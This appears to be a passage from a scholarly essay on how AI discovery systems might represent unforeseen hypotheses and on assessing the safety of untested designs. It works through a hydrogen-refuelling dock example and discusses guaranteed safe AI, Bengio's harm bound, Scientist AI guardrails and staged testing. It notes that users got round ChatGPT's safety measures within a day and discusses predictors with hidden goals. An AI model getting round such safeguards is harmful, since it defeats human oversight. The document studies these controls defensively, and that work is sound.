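Sampling plausible ideas is a poor way to investigate anything if they all predict the same observations. Yang, Yin and Wu (2026), in *Discovery Foundation Models*, propose systems that keep a record of competing explanations and revise it as evidence arrives. Each explanation must include its assumptions, the conditions under which it should hold, its predictions and a result that could refute it. Two explanations count as different only if they differ in mechanism, in when they apply or in how things should respond to an intervention, rather than just in wording.

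The film of the relief valve fitted both a helpful valve and a harmful one. A system that continues from the most common pattern might conclude that the valve was harmful. Holding both explanations could help, because the system can then look for a test whose expected result differs between them, such as the daily coin toss.

Yang and colleagues describe most current systems as working on a task that people have already set up, which they write as

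Q = (P, R, G, T, V)

P is the problem, R the way of representing it, G the goal, T the tools and V whatever evaluates the answer. SyntheMol-RL fits this description, and so does AlphaEvolve, for which people supply the scoring function. In the systems Yang and colleagues have in mind, the problem, representation and evaluation method can all change during the investigation. If an experiment contradicts a prediction, the system also has to work out what to revise, because the fault may lie in the theory, the measuring instrument or how someone carried out the procedure.

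Their example from a real laboratory is GALILEO, a system for finding drugs. It nominates a biological target and designs peptides, which are short chains of amino acids. Robots and people make and test the peptides, and the results change what the system tries next, including its choice of targets and its hypotheses about mechanisms. Over five rounds, it condensed the feedback into a reusable rule for designing peptides.

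GALILEO shows that such a loop can run in one field. Yang and colleagues keep this result separate from their broader claim about general-purpose systems, and it cannot show by itself that the explicit record of explanations made the difference. They rightly propose comparing systems with the same resources. The most useful comparison would run one model twice with the same limit on experiments, once with a list of rival explanations that it has to maintain and once without, and count how many conclusions from each run can be independently replicated.

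## Possibilities the system cannot yet express

A system can distinguish rival explanations only if it can express them, and it may be unable to express the most important one. The word "gene" did not exist in 1850, so no list of hypotheses about heredity from that year, however long, mentions genes. A critic can object that any possibility space someone writes down may have the same kind of gap.

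### Abbreviations and new concepts

In a note he added to his book in 2008, Sloman distinguishes two ways of extending a vocabulary. A *definitional* extension adds a word for something people could already express, such as "quadcopter" for "drone with four rotors". A *substantive* extension adds a concept that nobody can define in the old terms. Sloman's examples include "gene", "charge" and "chemical bond".

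Empiricist philosophers held that people can get such a concept only by experiencing instances of it, as they do with a new taste. Sloman replies that nobody could have got the concept of a gene this way; the word gets its meaning from the theory that uses it.

Gregor Mendel's work on peas shows how this happens. He crossed plants that had round seeds with plants that had wrinkled ones, and all the offspring had round seeds. When those offspring fertilised themselves, they produced 5,474 round seeds and 1,850 wrinkled ones, a ratio of nearly three to one. In modern terms, he explained this by supposing that every plant carries two copies of a factor and passes on one of them at random. A seed is wrinkled only if both its copies are of the wrinkled kind, which happens ½ × ½ = ¼ of the time. Mendel never saw a factor. The word means whatever comes in pairs and is passed on singly in the way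 his theory describes, and is not shorthand for a description of seeds.

Sloman disagrees with Popper about steps like this one, which extend a language. According to Sloman, Popper thought it a mistake to treat concepts as about as important as theories. Sloman attributes this view to an assumption that concepts are purely subjective, so only complete statements can be criticised objectively. He replies with a list of ways to criticise a classification. One is that a category needs splitting because its members relate differently to other things. In 1733 Charles du Fay found that rubbed glass repelled an electrified scrap of gold leaf, while rubbed resin attracted it. This gave him good reason to divide electricity into two kinds, later called positive and negative charge. Another criticism is that a concept leads to questions that no investigation seems able to answer, such as how fast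 the Earth moves through the aether.

Du Fay had grounds for distinguishing two kinds of electricity before he had much of a theory. This favours Sloman against a possible reply from Popper, that testing theories is enough because people judge a vocabulary by the theories they can state in it. However, Sloman's criteria are better for detecting a bad vocabulary than for finding a good one. Du Fay's observation left little doubt about which distinction to add, but Mendel's three-to-one ratio does not by itself suggest invisible factors in pairs.

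### Fodor's argument that nobody learns a concept

Jerry Fodor argued that learning can never add a concept of this kind. Rule and Piantadosi trace three versions of his argument, from 1975, 1981 and 2008. The first two combine roughly as follows:

1. To learn a concept is to form hypotheses about what it is and test them against experience.
2. A learner can test only hypotheses that it can already represent.
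3. A correct hypothesis about a concept must express that concept's content.
4. So the learner could already express the concept before learning it.
5. Most concepts that have their own word, such as "fox", are not built from simpler concepts.
6. So the learner did not assemble them from others, and they must be innate.

In a typical experiment, people see shapes with and without the label "dax" and work out that a dax is anything small or red. To consider this hypothesis, they must already have the concepts "small", "red" and "or". In Fodor's view, they learn only which of their available concepts goes with the word.

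Fodor accepted that his argument makes even the concept "carburetor" innate. In 2008 he extended the argument to complex concepts, claiming that people cannot learn "green or triangular" because anyone who can test that hypothesis already has the concept. He then suggested that experience might still produce concepts through a brain process that does not count as learning.

Some critics reject the premise that learning requires testing hypotheses, since people learn to avoid a food without testing a hypothesis. Kim Sterelny in effect rejects the premise that a learner must express a concept's content before learning the concept. In his account, a physics student can introduce a new symbol for mass and gradually connect it with force and acceleration. Sloman's view of theoretical terms implies a similar answer.

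Rule and Piantadosi reject three other assumptions. The first is that acquiring a concept must increase what a mind can express in principle. They argue that human minds are *Turing-universal*, able to carry out any computation that a computer can. If concepts are computations, learning a new one doesn't increase what such a mind can express in principle.

Real minds also have limited memory, which makes abbreviations more important than they look. Suppose someone can combine only five symbols at a time, and a certain concept takes six. She can group the six into two sets of three and name each set. The concept then takes only two symbols, so she can now think it.

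They also reject the premise that most one-word concepts have no internal structure. The concept "fox" could consist of simpler computations even if it can't be defined in terms of other concepts, much as a computer file consists of bits rather than smaller files.

Their last target is the assumption that a mind either has a concept or lacks it. They measure possession by degree:

degree of possession = T − R

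T is the total information needed to specify the concept, and R is how much of it the learner must still get from outside, so learning the concept reduces R. The paper illustrates this with two word processors. *The Hobbit* contains roughly 587,000 bits of information, and someone using an ordinary keyboard has to supply nearly all of it. With a program that has 19 unlabelled buttons, one for each chapter, the user supplies only the right order, which takes about 57 bits because there are 19! possible orders. Both programs can produce the same texts, but the second already contains far more of *The Hobbit*.

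This is a good reply to the claim that "carburetor" is innate in any interesting sense. Even on this reply, though, learning cannot enlarge what a mind could express with unlimited resources, and the same is true of the latent hypothesis spaces described earlier. The reply also depends on treating concepts as computations. Fodor thought that a concept is about dogs because it is causally connected to them, and being able to run every program does not supply that connection.

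A method Frank Ramsey devised in 1929 helps reconcile Fodor and Sloman. It states a theory without its new words by replacing each of them with "something". Mendel's theory becomes "There is something of which every pea plant has two copies, and it passes on one at random", followed by the rest of the theory. Every word in that sentence was available in 1850. So although "gene" was a substantive addition to the vocabulary of botany, the English of the time could already describe what genes do. A machine can likewise describe something it has no word for if its language lets it suppose that some unnamed thing has a certain role, though it still has to find the right sentence.

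### How to make room for a new possibility

Decision theorists face a version of this problem. Bayes' rule can never raise a probability of zero, so it gives no guidance when a reasoner encounters a possibility they had left out.

Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, build the set of possibilities from actions and outcomes. Each possible state of the world assigns one outcome to every action, so two actions and two outcomes give 2² = 4 states. Discovering a third outcome raises the number to 3² = 9. Europeans discovered a new outcome when they learned that sex could result in syphilis. Discovering a third action instead gives 2³ = 8 states, because each old state splits in two. One of the paper's examples of a new action is the nuclear chain reaction, a new way to produce familiar outcomes such as electricity and explosions.

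People can also discover a new link between an action and an outcome. During the French attempt to build the Panama Canal, doctors stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away. Mosquitoes that carried yellow fever bred in the bowls.

Suppose one of these doctors gives a 60% probability to foul air as the cause of the fever, 30% to filth and 10% to something that patients pass on to other people. A colleague then suggests that mosquitoes pick up a poison in the swamps and inject it. Under Karni and Vierø's rule, the old possibilities give up probability to the new one in proportion, so their relative odds stay the same. If the doctor gives the new idea 20%, the others share the remaining 80%:

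| Cause | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| foul air | 60% | 48% |
| filth | 30% | 24% |
| passed on by patients | 10% | 8% |
| poison from swamp mosquitoes | – | 20% |

Foul air is still twice as probable as filth and six times as probable as transmission from patients. The rule does not determine how much probability to give the new explanation, so the doctor has to choose the 20%.

The proportions can also be wrong. Suppose the colleague suggests instead that mosquitoes carry the fever from the sick to the healthy. The doctor had given transmission only 10% because nurses who touched patients seldom fell ill. If mosquitoes carry it, patients could pass on the disease without touching anyone, so transmission might now deserve as much probability as foul air. Keeping the odds at six to one would be a mistake, even though the doctor has observed nothing new, because he now knows of a way the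 old claim could be true.

In *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, Mahtani (2020) raises counterexamples to the rule and argues that no plausible restriction of it gives the right results. In *Awareness revision and belief extension*, Roussos (2024) responds by dividing the change into two stages. People first revise which possibilities they recognise, then extend their beliefs to the new ones. The doctor, for example, would first have to decide whether "passed on by patients" had always meant "by touch". If it had, transmission by mosquito is a new possibility, and the doctor can keep the old odds.

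Discoveries often bring new evidence as well as new possibilities. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) therefore combines the proportional rule with ordinary updating, and Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) allow a discovery to rule out some of the old states. There may be no single correct rule. In *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows*, Pettigrew asks whether the standard arguments for Bayesian updating also apply to new possibilities, and finds that arguments that support the same rule for new evidence no longer do so for new possibilities.

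### The catch-all hypothesis

A more cautious doctor could have reserved 20% for "something else" from the start. This *catch-all hypothesis* covers every explanation not on his list. When his colleague mentions swamp mosquitoes, he can move 15 of the 20 points to them and leave the probabilities of the other explanations unchanged. *Unforeseen Evidence* describes a catch-all event that contains "that which is not yet understood", and each discovery removes part of it.

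The probability given to "something else" is hard to update when new evidence arrives. Suppose the doctor gives foul air a 48% probability of being the cause, filth 24%, transmission 8% and something else 20%. He then learns that most patients lived beside a swamp. He thinks the chance of this was 80% if the cause was foul air, and 20% if it was either filth or transmission. He can't calculate the chance under "something else" without knowing what the something is. If that chance was zero, the probability of foul air rises to 86%, but if it was 100%, it rises only to 59%. In both cases foul air is eight times as probable as filth. The doctor can therefore compare the theories he knows, but he can't calculate how probable each one is.

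It is also hard to decide how much probability to give the catch-all. *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024) studies someone who draws objects one at a time and has beliefs about whether the next will be of a new kind. The naturalist trapping moths was in this position, and could estimate her chance of catching a new species from the number of species she had caught only once. Hypotheses about yellow fever do not arrive as random draws from a fixed source, so the doctor cannot estimate the chance of a new one this way.

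De Canson argues in *The Nature of Awareness Growth* that critics dismiss catch-alls too quickly. In her view, becoming aware of a possibility means learning to make finer distinctions, which orthodox Bayesianism can represent as a refinement. The doctor who hears about mosquitoes would then be dividing up a set of possibilities that his beliefs already covered. This removes the formal obstacle, but someone still has to choose the probabilities.

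Even an uncertain catch-all can affect when a system should act. The forum post *Open-minded updatelessness* considers AI systems that commit to a strategy before they have thought of an important hypothesis, such as a view of fairness that the other side in a negotiation might hold. The earlier a system commits, the less time it has to think of such hypotheses. A system that gives weight to its catch-all therefore has a reason to delay commitments it cannot undo.

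### Theories nobody had thought of

The philosopher Kyle Stanford used the history of science as evidence about the size of the catch-all. Spelda and Stritecky's *What Can Artificial Intelligence Do for Scientific Realism?* describes his argument that scientists have repeatedly replaced accepted theories with *unconceived alternatives*, theories that nobody had thought of earlier although the evidence available at the time supported them equally well. One of his cases is heredity, which Charles Darwin explained in 1868 by proposing that every part of the body sheds tiny particles that collect in the reproductive organs. Darwin did not consider that parents and children might resemble each other because both grew from the same inherited material. If scientists have often missed good alternatives, they are probably missing some now.

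Critics reply that Stanford's history is selective, or that his argument threatens only theories that scientists accepted by eliminating the rivals they knew of. Others believe only the parts of a theory that a successor would probably keep. Spelda and Stritecky worry that this strategy leads people to believe too little, and suggest training generative models on the available evidence and using them to generate phenomena that people would not have imagined. Because the models do not share human habits of thought, their output could reveal what scientists had overlooked.

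The suggestion is a reasonable way to get ideas, but Spelda and Stritecky go too far in expecting the output to provide knowledge of what is possible. The image generators described earlier would make the same mosaics whether or not the things they show were possible. A strange phenomenon in the output is also not yet a theory, so someone would have to explain it and then test whether it can occur.

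### The uses of a screwdriver

Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman made a more sweeping argument in 2022 about the uses of objects. A screwdriver can drive a screw, open a tin of paint, wedge a door or, on the end of a stick, spear a fish. They hold that such uses have no definite number or natural order, and that nobody can deduce each new use from the earlier ones. In their view, an algorithm works only within a set of possibilities defined in advance, so no algorithm can find all the uses. Organisms find new ones, they argue, because they have goals of their own and act to achieve them. They conclude that machines running algorithms cannot be as resourceful as living things.

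The obvious reply is that a finite rule can generate an unlimited set, as one rule did for the drone company's combinations of power supplies. Descriptions of uses are finite strings of characters, and a short program can list every such string, starting with the shortest. The list therefore includes any use that someone can describe in English. "Crack a coconut with an engine block", one of Kauffman's examples, would appear among the strings of 36 characters. Mendel's theory, in Ramsey's form, would appear much later.

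This reply refutes the claim that no algorithm can list the uses, but the list is worthless by itself. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 3 × 10⁵¹ strings of 36 characters, nearly all of them gibberish. A language model can produce sensible strings directly. But many sensible strings describe uses that would not work, and finding out which ones do may require testing them with real objects, such as a coconut and an engine block.

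Machines can also extend the vocabulary they start with. Program-learning systems such as DreamCoder mostly do this by definition, since they name combinations of operations they already have. BACON.4, which Gary Bradshaw, Pat Langley and Herbert Simon described in 1980, came closer to a substantive extension. It received the names of batteries and wires, along with the current that flowed when someone connected a given pair. Suppose the currents were:

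| | Wire 1 | Wire 2 | Wire 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery A | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Battery B | 4 | 6 | 12 |

The names don't explain why the wires differ, so the program assigns each wire a hidden number, which physicists call conductance. It takes these numbers, 2, 3 and 6, from the first row. Each current in the second row is twice the wire's hidden number. If a third battery drives a current of 5 through wire 1, the program can predict 7.5 for wire 2 and 15 for wire 3.

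At first "conductance" only abbreviates "current with battery A". But once the law holds for other batteries, someone could work out the conductance of a new wire without battery A. The word now gets its meaning from its place in the law, as "factor" did in Mendel's theory. This suggests that an abbreviation can become a new concept, so Sloman's two kinds of extension are less separate than they look. Roli and his colleagues could fairly point out that the programmers had designed BACON.4 to search for hidden numerical properties, so the program added conductance to its vocabulary but started with the general idea of such a property.

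The comparison with organisms also depends on the premise that people find new uses in a way no algorithm could reproduce. Examples of human ingenuity do not establish this, because the people in them might have been following an algorithm themselves, and people also miss some uses.

The argument is much stronger against anyone who claims to have a complete list of what an object can do. A program can print every description, but no general procedure can establish that we have checked all the important ones. The doctors in Panama knew about bowls, water, mosquitoes and fever, which were all the concepts they needed to describe the danger, but they still put the bowls under the beds.

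## Judging the safety of a design with no track record

The doctors in Panama could at least have learned from their patients, who kept falling ill. A design that nobody has built can't have injured anyone, so the absence of injuries is no evidence that it is safe.

Suppose a language model designs an automatic dock that refuels the drone company's fuel-cell drones with hydrogen. The company builds a prototype and refuels 1,000 drones without a leak. If the dock leaks with probability *p* each time, and the refuellings are independent, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* that would still produce such a run 5% of the time satisfies

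(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For small *p* this gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. If *n* independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. After 1,000 refuellings without a leak, the bound is 0.3%, so a company that refuels 100 drones a day could still have a leak every three or four days.

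In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) consider a self-driving car that covers a million miles without its test driver having to intervene. They conclude that it probably fails less than once in a million miles. The test supports this only weakly, because a car that averages one failure per million miles has a 37% chance of completing the test without any. The rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of three failures per million miles. Dalrymple and colleagues add that even a sound estimate could go out of date, for example if human drivers became more aggressive around self-driving cars.

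The rule also assumes that the tests resemble later use. If the company changes the valve or starts refuelling in winter, its 1,000 runs will have been done under somewhat different conditions. To judge how much of that evidence still applies, an engineer needs some theory of what makes docks leak.

Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, gives the example of a program that multiplies whole numbers by looking up each answer in a huge table of unknown origin. The program may pass 120 tests and still be wrong about any other pair of numbers. People trust an ordinary calculator because engineers can prove that its method works for every pair. Worden thinks large neural networks are like the table because a theory of one would be a list of billions of weights. He concludes that nobody can confidently extrapolate from their test results.

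If testers draw their pairs at random from those that users will enter, the rule of three also applies to the table, and 120 correct answers put its error rate below 2.5%. But random tests give little protection against someone who searches for the wrong entries, and they seldom include the unusual conditions in which a new machine may fail.

A good theory can make a design with no track record much safer. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. Better structural theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

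### Looking for failures in advance

Engineers have several methods for finding hazards before anything goes wrong. In *failure mode and effects analysis*, they list every part of a design, every way it could fail and what would follow. The dock's valve, for example, could stick open, stick shut or leak. Many teams then score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, and multiply the three scores. They have to guess the frequency score when a part has no history.

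A *hazard and operability study* identifies possible hazards by taking what ought to happen and varying it with a fixed list of guide words, such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse". Chemical engineers at the British company ICI developed the method in the 1960s. If hydrogen is supposed to flow into the drone, "more" suggests an overfilled tank, and "reverse" suggests hydrogen flowing from the drone back into the dock, which the designer may never have considered.

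Nancy Leveson of MIT developed *system-theoretic process analysis* partly because accidents can happen when every part works as intended. The analysts draw the system as a set of controllers that issue commands and receive feedback. They then consider four ways in which each command could be dangerous:

- the controller does not give it when it is needed
- the controller gives it when it should not
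- the command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order
- the command stops too soon or goes on too long

Opening the dock's valve is dangerous, for instance, if the nozzle is not in a drone.

All three methods rely on people to think of the failures, although the lists help people do this. In *reachability analysis*, a program works out every state that a model of the system can enter, including states nobody had thought of.

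### Every state of the refuelling dock

A simple model of the dock has three variables: whether a drone is present, whether the nozzle is in or out, and whether the valve is open or shut. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 states. Hydrogen escapes in any state where the valve is open and the nozzle is out. The language model's design has these rules:

- A drone can land or leave only while the nozzle is out.
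- The nozzle can go in only if a drone is present and the valve is shut.
- The valve can open only while the nozzle is in.
- The nozzle can come out only while the valve is shut.
- The valve can shut at any time.

The analysis starts from one state and follows every change that the rules allow:

1. The dock is empty, with the nozzle out and the valve shut. The only possible change is that a drone lands.
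2. With the drone present, it can leave again or the nozzle can go in.
3. With the nozzle in, it can come out again or the valve can open.
4. With the valve open, the only possible change is that it shuts, which leads back to the previous state.

No new states appear after that. The dock can enter four of the eight states, and hydrogen does not escape in any of them. This result covers every sequence of events the rules allow, however long, which no number of test runs could do.

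But the rules leave out power cuts. The design includes a spring that pulls the nozzle out if the power fails, so that a drone never gets trapped. The valve just stays where it is. Adding power cuts to the model gives a different result:

| Drone | Nozzle | Valve | Reachable without power cuts? | Reachable with power cuts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| absent | out | shut | yes | yes |
| present | out | shut | yes | yes |
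| present | in | shut | yes | yes |
| present | in | open | yes | yes |
| present | out | open | no | **yes, and hydrogen escapes** |
| absent | out | open | no | **yes, and hydrogen escapes** |
| absent | in | shut | no | no |
| absent | in | open | no | no |

A power cut during refuelling pulls the nozzle out while the valve is open. The drone can then fly away, which leads to the second dangerous state. The spring and the valve both do what the designer intended, so engineers who looked only for faulty parts could miss the problem. The 1,000 test runs would probably not have revealed it either. If the power fails during one refuelling in 10,000, there was a 90% chance that it never failed during the tests.

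The company can replace the valve with one that has a spring to shut it when the power fails. The system then cannot reach either dangerous state. But the model treats every change as instantaneous. If the nozzle takes one second to come out and the valve takes two to shut, hydrogen escapes for a second, and the analysis cannot show this because the model has no state for a half-shut valve.

Quantities such as pressure have infinitely many possible values, so programs often compute a range that is certain to contain the true one. Suppose the pressure in a drone's tank starts between 0 and 20 bar and rises by 50 to 60 bar a minute. After five minutes, it must be between 250 and 320 bar. A tank that can withstand 350 bar is safe. If the tank can withstand only 300 bar, the program would give a warning, but this may be a false alarm. For example, if the fullest tanks always fill most slowly,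 the pressure might never exceed 300 bar.

### Missed hazards and false alarms

The missing state for a half-shut valve is undergeneration, which hides hazards, and the false alarm about the tank is overgeneration. Programs that compute ranges are designed to overgenerate because a false alarm usually wastes an engineer's time, while a missed hazard may kill someone.

Too many false alarms can also hide hazards. Suppose an analysis lists 10,000 dangerous situations, of which 20 could really occur, and the reviewers have time to check 500 at random. On average, they will check only one of the 20.

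Widening the range of designs a system can propose adds harmful designs as well as useful ones. Screening proposals for resemblance to known hazards can miss new hazards.

### Why likelihood still matters

We can always think of another possible disaster. A bird might fly into the nozzle, or a meteorite might hit the hydrogen store, so a company that insisted on ruling out every disaster would never open a dock.

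*Probabilistic risk assessment* deals with this by estimating how often each chain of events can be expected to happen and how much harm it would do. Suppose the company can afford either the new valve, which prevents a leak expected once in 10,000 refuellings, or a stronger roof, which prevents an equally harmful leak expected once in ten million. The valve prevents a thousand times as much harm for the money. Someone who knew only that both leaks were possible would have no reason to prefer the valve.

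The method can even give a rate for an accident that has never happened. A *fault tree* breaks the accident into smaller failures whose rates engineers already know. If each of two hydrogen sensors fails once in 1,000 uses, both should fail together once in a million uses. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that multiplying the rates this way requires the failures to be independent. If both sensors share a power supply that fails once in 10,000 uses, the true rate is about a hundred times higher.

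In 1975, Norman Rasmussen led a study that applied this approach to American nuclear reactors. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe, which seemed the worst case, but the study found that smaller leaks and operators' mistakes contributed more to the overall risk. The accident at Three Mile Island four years later involved both, when a relief valve stuck open and operators misread what was happening. However, a 1978 review concluded that the study greatly understated the uncertainty in its figures.

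The case for using probabilities to divide up a budget is hard to rebut. But probabilities can rank only the hazards someone has already listed, so possibility-based methods are needed to find the others. The mere possibility of harm can also be reason enough to act when its probability is a guess, the harm would be severe and prevention is cheap. This was so for Sloman's people with their waterproof coverings.

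### Proofs about a model of the world

Dalrymple and colleagues want powerful AI systems to meet standards at least as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear plants. They call their approach *guaranteed safe AI*, and it has three components:

- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings
- a *safety specification*, which defines the acceptable effects
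- a *verifier*, which produces a proof or a bound on probability showing that the system meets the specification in the world model

In the dock example, the world model is the eight states and the rules for moving between them. The specification is that the valve is never open while the nozzle is out, and the verifier is the program that searches the states. Dalrymple and colleagues want the world model to cover every relevant effect and, where feasible, to include too many possibilities rather than too few. They think testing alone is inadequate. For example, testers spent months on ChatGPT before its release, but users got round its safety measures within a day.

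In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that this only moves the problem, because somebody has to show that the world model is accurate enough. He would rather spend the time asking directly what people are worried about. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of rules. Even with such rules, he thinks, it would be very hard to get data on the starting conditions accurate enough to prove much about the real world. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls these the two most substantive critiques.

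The dock example partly supports the critics, since the first proof was valid and the dock was still unsafe. But moving the problem can be useful, because an outside engineer could read the five rules and ask what happens when the power fails, whereas nobody could find that gap by reading a network's weights. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn models that can be checked in this way from experience, and cites work that measures how much accuracy the simplified model loses. Such a measurement would probably give little information about a power cut that the agent had never experienced.

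*Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) defines a system as safe if it never makes a false claim, and as trusted if people assume it is safe. It proves that any system that is both safe and trusted fails on some problems that a human can easily and provably solve, including problems in planning and in checking programs. The proofs resemble Turing's proof that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop. The definitions are strict, as the paper notes. A system that made one false claim in a billion would not count as safe, so the theorem would not apply to it.

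The best-known attempt to put the approach into practice is *Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains that it dropped plans to fund a dedicated machine-learning team because he expected fast-improving general-purpose models to acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA also cancelled a planned funding call for systems in which software controls physical equipment.

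The programme's current director, Nora Ammann, sets out its new plan in *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026). The plan moves £18 million into tools for writing and checking proofs, and its first applications are in cybersecurity. The programme originally aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through verified "gatekeepers", but Ammann writes that timely international agreement has become less likely. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

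ARIA attributes these changes to the pace of AI progress, not to the critics' arguments. Still, software is a better place to start than a hydrogen dock, because programmers write most of the rules that software follows.

### Acting on the most worrying plausible theory

A system can use many world models instead of one. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) consider a system that gives each of many theories a probability and updates these probabilities as data arrive. They estimate the risk of an action by taking the highest risk predicted by any theory that is plausible enough. They prefer this to averaging the predictions, weighted by probability, because the average would give the true theory little weight if it currently looked improbable.

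To decide which theories qualify, the system ranks them from most to least probable. A theory counts as plausible if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and every theory ranked above it. Then, given the data so far,

P(harm | action, true theory) ≤ max P(harm | action, theory)

where the maximum is over the plausible theories. With probability at least 1 − δ, this holds at every step, provided that

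α < δ × (starting probability of the true theory)

Suppose the company wants to fill a drone tank made of a new alloy on a cold day. Hydrogen makes some metals brittle, and the engineers have four theories about this one. Each started at 25%, and experiments have changed the probabilities:

| Theory | Probability now | Predicted chance that the tank bursts |
|---|---|---|
| hydrogen has no effect | 70% | 0.1% |
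| hydrogen weakens it slightly | 25% | 0.2% |
| it becomes brittle in the cold | 4% | 30% |
| it becomes brittle at any temperature | 1% | 90% |

For a 95% guarantee, δ is 0.05, so α must be below 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.0125. If the engineers choose 0.012, the third theory is plausible because 4% is more than 0.012 × 99%, but the fourth is not because 1% is less than 0.012 × 100%. The bound on the risk is therefore 30%, while the weighted average is about 2.2%. If the company accepts risks of up to 5%, it could fill the tank under a rule based on the average, but not under one based on the bound.

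This protection requires more caution as the number of theories grows. If a million theories start out equally probable, α has to be below one in 20 million, and almost any theory the data have not refuted can block an action. If the true theory is not on the list, its starting probability is zero and no value of α gives a guarantee.

Bengio and colleagues tried the rule in a simple game. A player repeatedly chooses one of ten levers, whose payouts depend on a hidden pattern of ten ones and zeros. A payout above a certain limit blows up the machine and ends the game. The 1,024 possible patterns are equally likely at the start, so a 95% guarantee requires α to be below about 0.00005.

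When α was very small, explosions were rare, but the rule rejected almost every action and the player earned little reward. When α was close to 1, explosions were frequent. At values in between, the rule did about as well as averaging the theories, and sometimes did worse on both reward and explosions. The acceptable risk per action has to be low, because 25 actions with a 10% risk each would blow up the machine 93% of the time.

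The theorem is sound, but the game does not show that using the theorem gives a better trade-off than averaging. The paper's list of open problems includes how to limit excessive caution and how to calculate the probabilities of so many theories.

### Scientist AI

The bound is closely related to Yoshua Bengio's larger proposal, *Scientist AI*, a system that would explain and predict the world without goals of its own. LawZero, the Montreal non-profit developing it, describes a generator that proposes ideas and a neutral estimator that checks them. This resembles Epstein's division between generators and testers.

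*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes how the estimator should learn. The estimator's training data would usually record that someone claimed the valve was safe, not that it was safe, so the estimator would have to infer whether the claim is true. It would weigh competing explanations by how well they account for the evidence. Training would never reward it for the effects of its predictions, which is meant to remove any incentive to manipulate people.

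A guardrail then compares the predicted odds of harm if the system releases an answer with the odds if it doesn't. If releasing the answer would raise the logarithm of the odds by at least some threshold, the system withholds it. Unlike the bound from 2024, this rule uses a probability averaged over the theories, with a threshold low enough to allow for error.

Small increases could still add up. If each answer raised the log-odds of harm by 0.1 and the effects accumulated, 50 answers would multiply the odds by e⁵, or about 148, raising a risk of one in 10,000 to about 1.5%. According to the paper, designers do have to check the risk of a whole deployment separately.

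Its main theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

The paper sorts untrained predictors into groups with similar scores on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply a group's share of dangerous predictors. The argument that R is tiny relies on serious harm requiring many errors. If a chatbot could harm its users only through 10,000 wrong safety judgements, and a predictor had an independent 1% chance of getting each one wrong, the chance of getting all 10,000 wrong would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

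The theorem does not assume independence, and the paper offers this figure only as an illustration. But the figure could be badly misleading, because a predictor with one false belief about hydrogen might make the same mistake 10,000 times. The theorem does not cover such mistakes, because it concerns predictors with hidden goals, not errors caused by missing data. It also does not show whether the data reveal the relevant hazards, which is the main worry about a design with no track record.

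LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) calls the result a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. Experiments to test those assumptions are still to come. Patriquin (2026), in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, reported in July that LawZero had about 40 staff and had not decided what its eventual product would be. Its immediate goal was a guardrail for other companies' models. Later that month, LawZero (2026) announced that NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating the core components.

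*AI Safety* (2026) treats Scientist AI as one part of a larger system that also includes independent verification and operational controls. That role seems right for new designs, because independent checks might catch hazards that the predictor's data do not reveal.

### Testing in stages

Somebody eventually has to try the new design, and testing it in stages limits the damage if something goes wrong. The company could simulate the dock first, then run it with nitrogen, which does not burn, and then run it with hydrogen outdoors with nobody nearby. Before each stage, the company should decide which results would make it stop testing.

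Engineers can also create rare conditions on purpose in the early stages. Suppose they cut the power during 300 nitrogen refuellings and nothing leaks. By the rule of three, the chance of a leak during a power cut is below 1%. If the power fails in one refuelling in 10,000, leaks from this cause should happen less than once in a million refuellings. Without deliberate power cuts, the company would need three million leak-free refuellings to get the same bound. This method works only for hazards that somebody has identified, and the calculation covers only leaks caused by power cuts.

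A drug trial in London in March 2006 showed why each step should be small. Six volunteers received TGN1412, an antibody that no human had taken before, at a dose 500 times lower than one that had seemed safe in animals. The doctors treated them minutes apart, and all six became critically ill. European guidance now recommends giving a new drug to one person first and waiting before treating the next. The same caution makes sense for a drug that an AI system has designed.

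An AI system that can order experiments from a robotic laboratory may propose them faster than people can review them. One solution is to let it run experiments within limits people have already approved, and make it wait for permission to go outside them.

Some AI companies apply a similar idea to the models themselves. Dalrymple and colleagues describe the AI Safety Levels that Anthropic introduced in 2023 as part of its voluntary commitments, under which more capable models require stricter precautions. The levels depend on what a model could do or help someone do, so the company can tighten precautions before an accident happens.

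American workplace rules already require some of these steps. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration requires laboratories that use hazardous chemicals to keep a written plan that states when a procedure needs prior approval. Plants that hold large amounts of dangerous chemicals must analyze their hazards, and approved methods include failure mode and effects analysis, hazard and operability studies, and fault trees. A new plant must also have a safety review before it starts up.

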